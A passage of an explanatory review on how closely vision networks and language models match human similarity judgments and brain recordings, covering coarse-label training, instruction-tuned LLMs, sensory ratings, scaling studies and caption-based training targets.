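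Mehta and Bonner reduced both kinds of network to their largest directions of variation and compared them with people again. When they kept three or more directions, the coarse network matched human judgments better, so the 1,000-class network didn't simply have the same structure beneath finer detail.

### Do the labels carry human knowledge?

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its main directions of variation may reflect distinctions that matter in human language. The new networks could then have learned these distinctions from the labels. With eight classes, each label carries at most three bits of information about a photograph. But as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, this doesn't limit how much knowledge went into drawing the boundaries between classes.

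The researchers tried several other sources of labels. One was WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, which lets researchers replace a specific category with a broader one. Another was a set of hand-made classes that sorted the ImageNet categories by whether something is natural or artificial, small enough to hold in a hand or larger, and usually found indoors or outdoors. A language model made the first assignments, and the researchers corrected them.

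| Source of the labels | Number of classes | Match with human judgments, compared with 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images with captions) | 2 to 64 | Better with any number of classes |
| AlexNet (category labels) | 2 to 64 | Better with any number of classes |
| Vision transformer (category labels) | 2 to 64 | Better with any number of classes |
| DINOv3 (images only) | 2 to 64 | Better with eight or more |
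| WordNet | 2 to 57 | Better with ten or more |
| Hand-made | 8 | Better, but slightly below CLIP-derived classes |

The method works with hand-made and WordNet classes, so it doesn't require a trained network as a source. But people chose those categories, so these results don't address the objection about human knowledge. DINOv3 is a more relevant control because it learned without captions or category labels. Classes derived from it still improved the match with human judgments when there were at least eight, so the source network doesn't need to have learned from language, though people still chose the photographs.

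Training on broad classes doesn't help if the classes ignore what the images show. Mehta and Bonner also derived classes from the pixels of shrunken photographs, and this mainly separated the photographs by features such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. With the WordNet classes, the match with human judgments rose as the number of classes grew from two to 57, so fewer classes aren't always better.

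### The match with the brain

Mehta and Bonner compared the coarse networks with fMRI recordings from eight people viewing natural scenes and electrode recordings from two macaques viewing THINGS photographs. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched brain activity at least as well as those trained on 1,000. In people, networks trained on the hand-made classes did about as well as the 1,000-class networks, while those trained on WordNet classes did better than the 1,000-class networks only when there were 57 classes.

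Training made little difference in early visual areas. In the macaques' primary visual cortex, an untrained network had the highest score. The advantage of coarse training in higher areas also depended on the measure. By the encoding score, which allows a network's features to be reweighted, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 equaled it. This suggests that coarse training mostly changes how heavily a network weights its features, rather than adding information about brain activity that the 1,000-class network lacks.

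These results fit poorly with the idea that harder tasks make networks more brain-like. Naming the 1,000 categories is harder, in Cao and Yamins's sense, than naming the eight hand-made classes, because anyone who knows the category can look up its class. Yet networks trained on the easier task matched the human brain about as well and matched human judgments better. Both tasks use natural photographs, however, so the results are compatible with the view that a much simpler task would not be enough.

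### Broad groups and fine distinctions

The THINGS comparison favors networks that get the broad groups right, because most of the roughly 1.1 million pairs formed from its 1,484 objects contain objects from different groups, such as an animal and a tool. A network could therefore score well by RSA even if its similarities among animals differ from people's. Mehta and Bonner accept that people also need finer distinctions than eight classes can teach, and they suggest training a network on broad classes first and finer ones later.

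The best training conditions may therefore differ between broad and fine distinctions. Coarse labels improved the overall arrangement most, while captions helped CLIP tell similar cars apart and, in ready-made networks, were associated with a closer match for individual objects. The object-matching test that Takahashi and colleagues used could show whether networks trained on coarse labels also capture the finer human distinctions.

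## How closely do language models match human concepts without human senses?

Vision networks learn from pictures, and people also look at pictures in most similarity tasks. A language model trained only on text has to learn about foxes from what people write about them. People write about how things look, sound and taste, so a model can learn a good deal about these qualities indirectly. Some psychologists doubt that this is enough, because they consider sensory experience an essential part of a concept. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that people born with limited vision seem to represent colors much as sighted people do.

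### Asking a model or reading its activations

Some researchers compare a language model's activation vectors for different words, much as they compare a vision network's activations for different pictures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language model representations to predict the THINGS odd-one-out choices, and the accuracy was below a noise ceiling of 67.67%.

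Other researchers give the model much the same instructions that human participants received, collect its answers, and find an arrangement of the concepts that fits them.

Comparing a model's activation vectors for two things can give different results from asking the model how similar they are. A word's activation vector depends on the layer and the surrounding text, so there is no single vector for "fox". The model's answer also depends on everything it computes after the layer where the vector was recorded, including whether it treats the text as a question. The model may also contain information that doesn't affect its answer. And a question that names two things lets the model compare them directly, while vectors recorded separately can't reflect that comparison.

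### Seventy-seven models and 128 objects

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested which properties of a language model go with a closer match to people. They relied on answers because there is no general way to find the layers that hold knowledge of concepts in models with different designs. Their method had four steps:

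1. Choose 128 of the 1,854 THINGS objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, that vary in familiarity, size, and whether they are living or artificial.
2. Ask each of 77 models 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third.
3. Give each object 30 numbers, and adjust them until objects that the model judged more similar lie closer together.
4. Rotate, shift and rescale this arrangement to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculate R², the share of the variation in the human arrangement that it explains.

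The human arrangement came from odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues collected from people looking at photographs. The models read words instead, so some of the mismatch may come from that difference. The two studies also fitted their arrangements with different algorithms, but the algorithms gave nearly the same arrangement when Studdiford and colleagues applied both to the same human judgments.

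The models' R² scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-J to 0.49 for the best model, an instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Scores around 0.1 are hard to interpret because unrelated arrangements would also match to some extent.

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests instead of simply continuing a text, was the strongest predictor of a human-like arrangement. The table compares versions of the same models with and without this training.

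| Model | R² without instruction training | R² with instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction training brings a model's representations closer to people's. The size of some of the jumps suggests that at least part of the effect has a simpler explanation: a model without this training may already arrange objects in a fairly human way but answer badly because it has only learned to continue text. Comparing the two versions' activations would help to separate these possibilities.

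A few developers release versions of a model from several stages of its later training. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.39 after training on example answers and to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, then stayed at 0.41 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, R² rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and then 0.36 over the first two stages, but fell to 0.24 after reinforcement learning.

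### Which other ingredients mattered?

Newer language models tend to be larger and to be trained on more text, so many of their properties rise together. Studdiford and colleagues therefore examined each property alone and then all of them in one regression, which explained 78% of the variation in R² among the models.

| Property | Correlation with R² on its own | Effect with the other properties held constant |
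|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each activation vector | 0.54 | Positive |
| Width of the units that process each word's vector | 0.40 | Positive |
| Length of text the model can take in | 0.35 | Positive |
| Attention heads, which combine information across words | 0.52 | Negative |
| Parameters | 0.45 | No clear effect |
| Layers | 0.41 | No clear effect |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | No clear effect |
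| Vocabulary size | 0.10 | No clear effect |

Larger language models matched people better, unlike the vision networks in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, but the number of parameters did not improve the regression's predictions once it included the width of the layers. Wider layers may give a model more room to represent distinctions among concepts, or width may correlate with something the researchers couldn't measure, such as the quality of the training text. The type of simple function inside each unit made no difference.

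The main results also held for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Among the objects, models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They also did better on concrete words and on typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings.

Models that did well on standard benchmarks were usually more human-like, but the strength of the link varied by benchmark. R² had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, 0.71 with the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 0.68 with a test of following instructions. The correlation was only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps. GPT-5.4 scores about 91% on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with much lower scores matched people better. Models may have matched people better because they knew more about the objects or because they followed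 the instruction more closely. The benchmark results fit both explanations, since the task requires both abilities.

### Judging sounds, colors and tastes from text

Most of the 128 objects are familiar things that people often write about. Sensory qualities such as the timbre of an oboe might be harder to learn from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the codes for two colors. After three examples of human ratings, each model rated how similar the two stimuli were. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data.

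| Stimuli | Highest reported correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch (25 tones over two octaves) | 0.92 |
| Loudness (8 tones) | 0.89 |
| Color (14 colors) | 0.89 |
| Consonants (16 recordings) | 0.57 |
| Taste (10 flavors) | 0.54 |
| Timbre (12 instruments) | 0.42 |

Pitch and loudness are probably easy for language models because a single number can describe each sound, and sounds with nearby numbers tend to seem similar. But the models also reproduced a less obvious feature of human hearing. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also had a peak at one octave.

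Although GPT-4's score for consonants, 0.57, is one of the lower ones, it is about as good as the data allow, because the average ratings from two halves of the human group had a correlation of only 0.46. There is no comparable measure of human agreement for taste or timbre.

Xu and colleagues covered far more concepts by asking for ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part. The researchers compared four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini) with individual human raters, using the agreement between human raters as the standard.

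For the first group of scales, a model's ratings differed from people's no more than people's ratings differed from one another in 16 of 28 combinations of model and scale. This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions, and all six of those were GPT-4's. Individual raters are noisy, so this standard is easier to meet than matching the human average. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models came closer to people's sensory ratings, but all of them still differed from people more than people differed from one another.

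The gap between models and people depends more on which aspect of a word they rate than on the word itself. A model may rate the pleasantness of "flower" much as people do, but do poorly at rating how much people experience a flower with their hands. Xu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern after adjusting for how concrete each word is. They suggest actions might be hardest because people rarely write about them, or because learning about them depends more on having a body.

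These results are compatible with the high correlations for pitch and color because the studies asked different questions. Marjieh and colleagues asked how similar two colors or tones are, and much of the answer can be inferred from their physical descriptions. Xu and colleagues asked how strongly a concept involves a sense, which depends on how people encounter the thing in daily life.

### What images add

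GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. Xu and colleagues checked whether the models trained on images improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. A scale's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that the correlation between model and human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4 on visual experience, and from 0.26 to 0.91 on how easy a thing is to imagine.

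This suggests that images help, but GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for vision. GPT-4 improved on the average of the other two models by 0.15 for color, about the same as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). The researchers attribute the improvement to better training on text.

Among Studdiford and colleagues' models, training on images had no effect by itself and a negative effect after the regression accounted for other properties. Few of their models had learned from images, so the negative result may be unreliable. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, and found a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings of visual experience. Learning from images evidently doesn't guarantee a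 good match with people, even on visual questions.

Images may matter more when the task is to compare objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models and people the odd-one-out task using all 1,854 THINGS objects. Ramidi and Scharp report that the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which takes in images, and that the researchers summarized each system's choices with 66 dimensions. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or has a fine pattern. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images and text made choices more consistent with people's. But ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 come from different companies, so images aren't the only difference between them.

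### Rocks

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, showed photographs of 360 rocks of 30 types to models that accept both images and text. Each model rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, and the researchers used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. For CLIP and a ResNet, they measured distances between activation vectors instead.

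They then rotated each arrangement to fit one based on human judgments, in which most dimensions correspond to a recognizable property, such as lightness, grain size or shininess. They also tested whether each arrangement could predict how people sorted 120 of the rocks into ten types. The prediction assumes that people tend to choose the type whose known examples are most similar to the rock they are sorting.

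| Source of the arrangement | Average correlation with the human dimensions | Correlation for red–green hue | Variation in human sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ratings | 0.76 | 0.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, ratings | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ratings | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86% |
| Gemma 3, ratings | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74% |
| CLIP, activations | 0.65 | 0.09 | 73% |
| ResNet, activations | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55% |
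| People, ratings | – | – | 84% |

Arrangements based on GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted human sorting better than the arrangement based on people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings contain less noise, which is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. When the researchers added five more properties that people had rated and let the weight of each dimension vary, GPT-4o's lead shrank to 92.7% against 92.1%.

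The correlations with individual dimensions don't reflect how much weight a system gives each one, because the fitting procedure could stretch each dimension separately. This may be why Qwen2.5-VL had the best average correlation but predicted sorting worse than GPT-4o did.

The comparison also doesn't show that language made the difference, because the models that gave ratings could compare the two photographs directly, while CLIP processed each one separately. Sanders and colleagues suspect that this helped, but they would need to compare activations from all the models to find out how much.

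### Answers that change with the task

If a person or a model has one stable arrangement of concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same one. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The three tasks were listing and checking an object's properties, choosing which of two objects is more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs on a seven-point scale.

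The human arrangements agreed closely, although the property lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other judgments came from Americans years later. The arrangement from one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in the arrangement from another. GPT-3's similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the results of either other task. The next table shows how well each of GPT-3's tasks matched each human task.

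| GPT-3's task | Human property lists | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may lack a stable core of concepts behind its answers. The table is also consistent with a milder interpretation, that GPT-3 had the relevant information but mainly failed to express it on a numerical scale. Its property lists matched human ratings slightly better than the human property lists did (89% against 84%). Much of the agreement comes from the easy division between tools and reptiles. The activations gave another arrangement, which shared 66% of its variation with the one from GPT-3's property lists.

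Models newer than GPT-3 also match people much better on some tasks than on others. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensations and actions, feelings and other internal states, social content, and associations with other words. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favorite concert.

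One study measured whether the same nouns drew a large share of answers in each category from models as from people. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than people. Larger models did no better. The human answers were originally in German, which could account for some of the gap, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

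The same models did far better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly a word relates to color, emotion, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models scored higher. The two tasks used different words and human data, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

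Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features inside Gemma models that tracked dimensions such as social content. Strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the corresponding kind, so the models had some of the information that was missing from their lists. Researchers would have missed this information if they had studied only the lists, but they might have overestimated how human-like the lists would be from the activations alone.

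Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and action ratings for about 2,400 English words, then used RSA to compare its ratings of other words with people's. The similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.58, so the model learned more than the ratings of particular English words. Training with questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge helped much less. This suggests that the original model had some useful knowledge but no good way to turn it into human-like ratings, although the training may have added knowledge too.

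### Are the models repeating what people wrote?

People have written a great deal about which things are similar, and researchers have published many of their datasets of similarity judgments online. A model might match human judgments because its training text contained them, in which case its score would measure memorization rather than how it represents the objects.

Several results suggest that the models aren't simply copying human ratings from their training data. Marjieh and colleagues collected new human data on pitch and consonants that couldn't have been in the models' training data, and GPT-4 matched these about as well as people matched one another. The rock photographs are another good test, because it's very unlikely that any text contains similarity ratings for tens of thousands of pairs of them. Studdiford and colleagues found a notably close match with people for fastText,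 a much smaller and simpler program that gives each word one fixed vector based on ordinary text. FastText can't answer questions, so it can't repeat a remembered rating.

The models may also be applying general descriptions of similarity, which is harder to rule out. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, its explanations mentioned octaves for pitch and tongue and lip position for consonants, both of which textbooks cover. A model could combine such rules with the description of a new stimulus and give human-like answers without having learned anything else about sound.

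The researchers' color-naming experiment shows how strongly the language of a question can influence GPT-4's answers. They gave the model codes for 330 colors and asked it to choose from 15 names in English or Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 made the same distinction when asked in Russian. In English, its choices had a similarity of 0.59 to people's, while two human studies had a similarity of about 0.73 to 0.75. It chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colors, compared with 15 for people. This error suggests that the model was working out an answer from imperfect knowledge rather than recalling one.

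Even if language models don't copy individual human judgments, they learn from text that people wrote. A close match is therefore good evidence that a model can recover much of how people organize concepts from human descriptions, but much weaker evidence that it would form the same concepts without those descriptions.

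## Which training conditions bring a network closer to the human brain?

Much of the work on brain-like networks goes back to a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes how they trained thousands of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, to categorize pictures but not to imitate a brain. They then used a linear map from each network's activations to predict neural responses in monkeys that saw the same images. The last layer best predicted responses in the inferotemporal cortex, and a middle layer best predicted responses in V4, an earlier visual area.

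Networks that recognized objects more accurately also tended to predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) cites an overall correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and the match with this part of the brain, although the link was already weaker among the most accurate networks. According to the paper, the overall trend supported an older theory that object recognition shaped the inferotemporal cortex, and suggested that progress in AI would automatically give neuroscientists better models of vision.

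### When better recognition stopped helping

By 2023, the relationship had reversed, with newer, more accurate networks predicting inferotemporal neurons less well. Linsley and colleagues found this in three sets of monkey recordings on the Brain-Score benchmark. They then tested 135 networks on other recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but at many different positions, so the researchers could see which parts of an image the neurons responded to. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than one with 74.3%. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that often appear near faces, but in the most accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background.

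Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks matched neural responses on Brain-Score better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in those responses. Up to that point, more training data also went with a better match. Among more accurate networks, nothing the researchers checked, including size, design and variety of training data, could explain why some matched better than others. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognizes ImageNet objects more accurately than people do, matched the inferotemporal cortex only about as well as a small network from 2019.

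These comparisons show that accuracy no longer predicts well how closely a network matches the brain, but they don't show that higher accuracy makes the match worse. The networks were ready-made and differed in many ways besides accuracy, and the newer recordings came from regions that respond especially to faces. Linsley and colleagues also found that the match improved when networks were given extra training on which parts of an image people consider informative, so the problem seems to lie more in what networks learn than in their design.

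### Scaling up under controlled conditions

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tried to separate the effects of network size and training data. They point out that earlier studies, including one by Conwell and colleagues (2024), often relied on ready-made networks. They therefore trained more than 600 of their own, mostly on ImageNet and EcoSet, using from one picture per category to the full collections. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas in monkeys and with data on which objects primates tend to confuse.

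They fitted a curve to each kind of score, where 1 is the highest score the data allow:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioral score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. The neural score approaches a limit of only 0.48, and each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31% of the remaining distance to it. The behavioral score has no such limit, but it rises so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take roughly 10^32 operations, far more than any network in the study used. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold far beyond the sizes they tested.

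Adding training data improved the match more than adding parameters did. For the best match, a tenfold increase in computation should go toward an estimated fivefold increase in data and a network about twice as large. The benefit was greatest for behavior, followed by the inferotemporal cortex, and smallest for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first visual area of the cortex. Networks of different designs started at different levels but reached similar scores, and training without labels led to a similar plateau.

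One reason for the similar scores may be that most networks learn the same brain-like features. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that the dimensions the networks shared best matched human fMRI recordings. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

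Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The difference may come from the training methods and data of recent ready-made networks, which Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled study didn't try to reproduce. On behavior, Gokce and Schrimpf found that more accurate networks confuse objects in more human-like ways, while Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks rely on different parts of an image than people do. Both findings could be true, since a network can make the same mistakes as people for different reasons.

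### Which images help?

Adding training images helps less if they are the wrong kind. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, networks trained on Places-365, a set of scene photographs, matched the brain less well than expected from the trend for ImageNet and EcoSet, and training on handwritten digits barely helped.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) compares networks of two designs trained on four image collections. Those trained on about a million ImageNet photographs predicted neurons' responses better than those trained on 1.8 million scenes, 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images. The training objectives probably differed too, because a network learns different things from captions than from category labels. Still, the result makes it unlikely that adding more internet images is enough on its own to bring a network closer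 to the brain.

Training on more varied images also seems to bring a network closer to the brain. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) covers regions of the human brain that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Networks trained on a wide range of objects or scenes predicted activity in these regions better than networks of the same design trained only on faces.

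### Varying one thing at a time

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) separately varied a network's size, its amount of training and the type of images it learned from. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer, from scratch. DINOv3 learns without labels, so it can learn from images that don't show everyday objects.

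They compared the networks with fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom saw about 10,000 natural scenes, and with the THINGS MEG recordings of four people. They used three scores:

- The **encoding score** is a correlation here instead of R².
- The **spatial score** measures whether later layers best predict brain regions farther from V1.
- The **temporal score** measures whether later layers best predict later brain activity.

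Training had the largest effect on the encoding score. For the largest network, with 7 billion parameters, the average fMRI score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The network reached half its final score after about 2% of its training, or roughly 800 million images.

Size had a smaller effect. The table shows the final scores of four networks trained in the same way on the same 1.7 billion images.

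| Network | Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Making the network about 52 times as large added only 0.011. Most of the gain was in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter network comes from a separate analysis, so it isn't clear whether the trend continues beyond the giant network.

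To test how the type of image affects brain similarity, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the large network on 10 million images each. The first learned from human-centered photographs from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three came to match the brain better during training, which suggests that some useful visual features occur in very different kinds of images. But the network trained on human-centered photographs did best on all three scores, with an advantage in both V1 and the prefrontal cortex.

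The researchers suggest that this network did best because its training images resemble what people see in daily life. But those images also resemble the pictures used in the brain experiments. A network trained only on images of cells has not been trained to tell a kitchen from a street, so it would be poor at predicting anyone's brain response to them. Recording people's brain activity while they look at satellite images would help separate the two explanations.

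### Early and late in training

The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 came close to its final brain-similarity score for V1 and other sensory areas early in training, but took much longer for prefrontal areas. The farther a region was from V1, the longer the model generally took to reach half its final score for that region (a correlation of 0.91). In the MEG recordings, the model likewise matched the brain's first responses to a picture earlier in training than it matched activity more than a second later.

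The brain regions that the network matched last also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88), be thicker (0.77) and have slower activity (0.71). They tend to have less myelin, the coating that speeds up signals between neurons (−0.85). Raugel and colleagues see a parallel between the network's training and the brain's development in childhood.

These correlations cover at most 15 regions, and they aren't independent evidence, because all of these properties tend to change together from the sensory areas to the prefrontal cortex. A simpler explanation for the parallel is that almost any learner has to pick up edges and textures before it can recognize more complex things. The study includes no recordings from children, and it tested only one family of networks.

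### What does a score of 0.1 mean?

The average encoding score was 0.107, which, when squared, corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in brain activity. But scores differed widely between regions, and the best-predicted voxel scored 0.45, or about 20% of the variation. The average can be low even when many voxels are predicted much better. For example, if a fifth of the voxels scored 0.40 and the rest scored 0.03, the average would be about 0.10.

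Noise also lowers the score. Even a perfect model can't predict random fluctuations in a recording, so its correlation with the recording can't exceed the square root of the recording's reliability. Reliability here means the correlation between two recordings of the same person's responses to the same pictures. A score of 0.10 is half the maximum for a voxel with a reliability of 0.04, where the ceiling is 0.20, but an eighth of the maximum for a voxel with a reliability of 0.64, where the ceiling is 0.80.

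Raugel and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, so we can't tell how far their networks are from a perfect match. Their scores are still useful for comparing networks. With 10,000 pictures, chance typically shifts the correlation for a single voxel by only about 0.01, and averaging over many voxels and eight people reduces this further. All the networks are also compared using the same people and pictures, so noise affects their scores similarly. The difference between 0.096 and 0.107 can therefore be real, though it is small compared with the effect of training.

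Studies that do estimate a ceiling reach very different figures. Gokce and Schrimpf's limit of 0.48 is about half the maximum for monkey neurons. The best video networks in Höfling and colleagues' study matched the agreement between different people's brain responses. This is a more lenient standard than a noise ceiling because each person's brain also responds in ways that others' don't.

### Descriptions of scenes

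A language model can help predict how the visual cortex responds to a picture even if the model has never processed an image. *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) used the same fMRI recordings of people viewing natural scenes as Raugel and colleagues. Five people had captioned each scene. The researchers turned each caption into a vector with MPNet, a language model trained only on text, and averaged the five vectors for each scene.

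These vectors predicted activity across the higher visual areas, as measured by both RSA and the encoding score. In the regions tested, the encoding score came close to the agreement between one participant and the average of the other seven. The researchers also predicted a caption vector from a person's brain activity and searched 3.1 million other captions for the closest match, which was often a good description of what the person had seen.

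Vectors for whole captions matched the brain better than vectors for the names of the objects in the scene, and better than the average of separate vectors for each word. But grammar seemed to matter little, since MPNet gave scrambled captions nearly the same vectors as the originals, with an average correlation of 0.91. The match apparently depends on which things and actions appear together.

Doerig and colleagues then tested whether caption vectors make a good training target. They trained ten vision networks to predict a scene's caption vector from its image, and ten others to predict which categories of object it contained. Both groups had the same design, the same random starts and the same 48,000 images. The networks trained on captions matched higher visual areas better than those trained on categories. They also did better than nearly all of 13 existing networks, including CLIP,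 even though many of those had trained on far more images. And they matched the brain better than the caption vectors themselves did, which suggests that higher visual areas keep some visual information that captions leave out.

This is good evidence that the training target matters, because only the target differed between the two groups. It doesn't show that the brain needs language to see. MPNet had learned from a great deal of text, so its vectors contain human knowledge about how things are related. Doerig and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants, who had to say whether they had seen each scene before, might have silently described the scenes to remember them. A detailed target isn't always necessary, since Mehta and Bonner's eight broad classes worked about as well as 1,000 categories.

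### The middle layers of language models

Other researchers compare language models with brain activity in people reading or listening to stories. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and the brain in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*; 22 of the studies used encoding scores. They conclude that a model's middle layers tend to match brain activity better than its last layers.

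One likely reason is that the last layers have to predict the next word, while the middle layers hold more general information about the text's meaning. The review cites Skean and colleagues, who found that middle layers are also more useful than final ones for many other tasks. It also describes work by Antonello and Cheng, in which the middle layers formed more complex combinations of meaning during training as the match with the brain improved.

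The evidence that larger models match the brain better is mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that the match rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give the linear map more variables for predicting brain activity. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

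López-Cardona and colleagues still see the evidence as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they take to predict that larger and more capable models will match the brain better. That seems too generous to the hypothesis, because if Lin and colleagues are right, some of the apparent convergence comes from the width of the models rather than from what they have learned.

### Why untrained networks match early visual cortex

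In vision, too, an untrained network can score surprisingly high. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ordinary convolutional networks with random weights matched the brain fairly well, while vision transformers started lower. Mehta and Bonner found that training changes the match with early visual areas very little.

Even an untrained convolutional network resembles early vision in some ways because of its design. Each neuron in V1 responds to a small part of the visual field, mostly to edges and contrast. A convolutional network also processes small patches of an image, applies the same filters everywhere and combines nearby results. Even a random filter responds differently to a plain patch and one with a sharp edge, and a linear map can combine many such filters to approximate what V1 neurons respond to.

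Random filters don't work nearly as well for predicting higher visual areas, where the response depends more on what the picture shows. They don't respond similarly to a fox and a cat if the two photographs have different colors and backgrounds. The 2021 study found that a trained ResNet predicted responses much more accurately than the same network with random weights in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places.

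However, a network with random weights can still match the brain well if its design is carefully chosen. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, Kuhn et al. (2025) used a computer search to select network designs by their brain scores. The resulting untrained networks scored higher than trained image classifiers, but in a sense the search had already fitted their designs to the brain.

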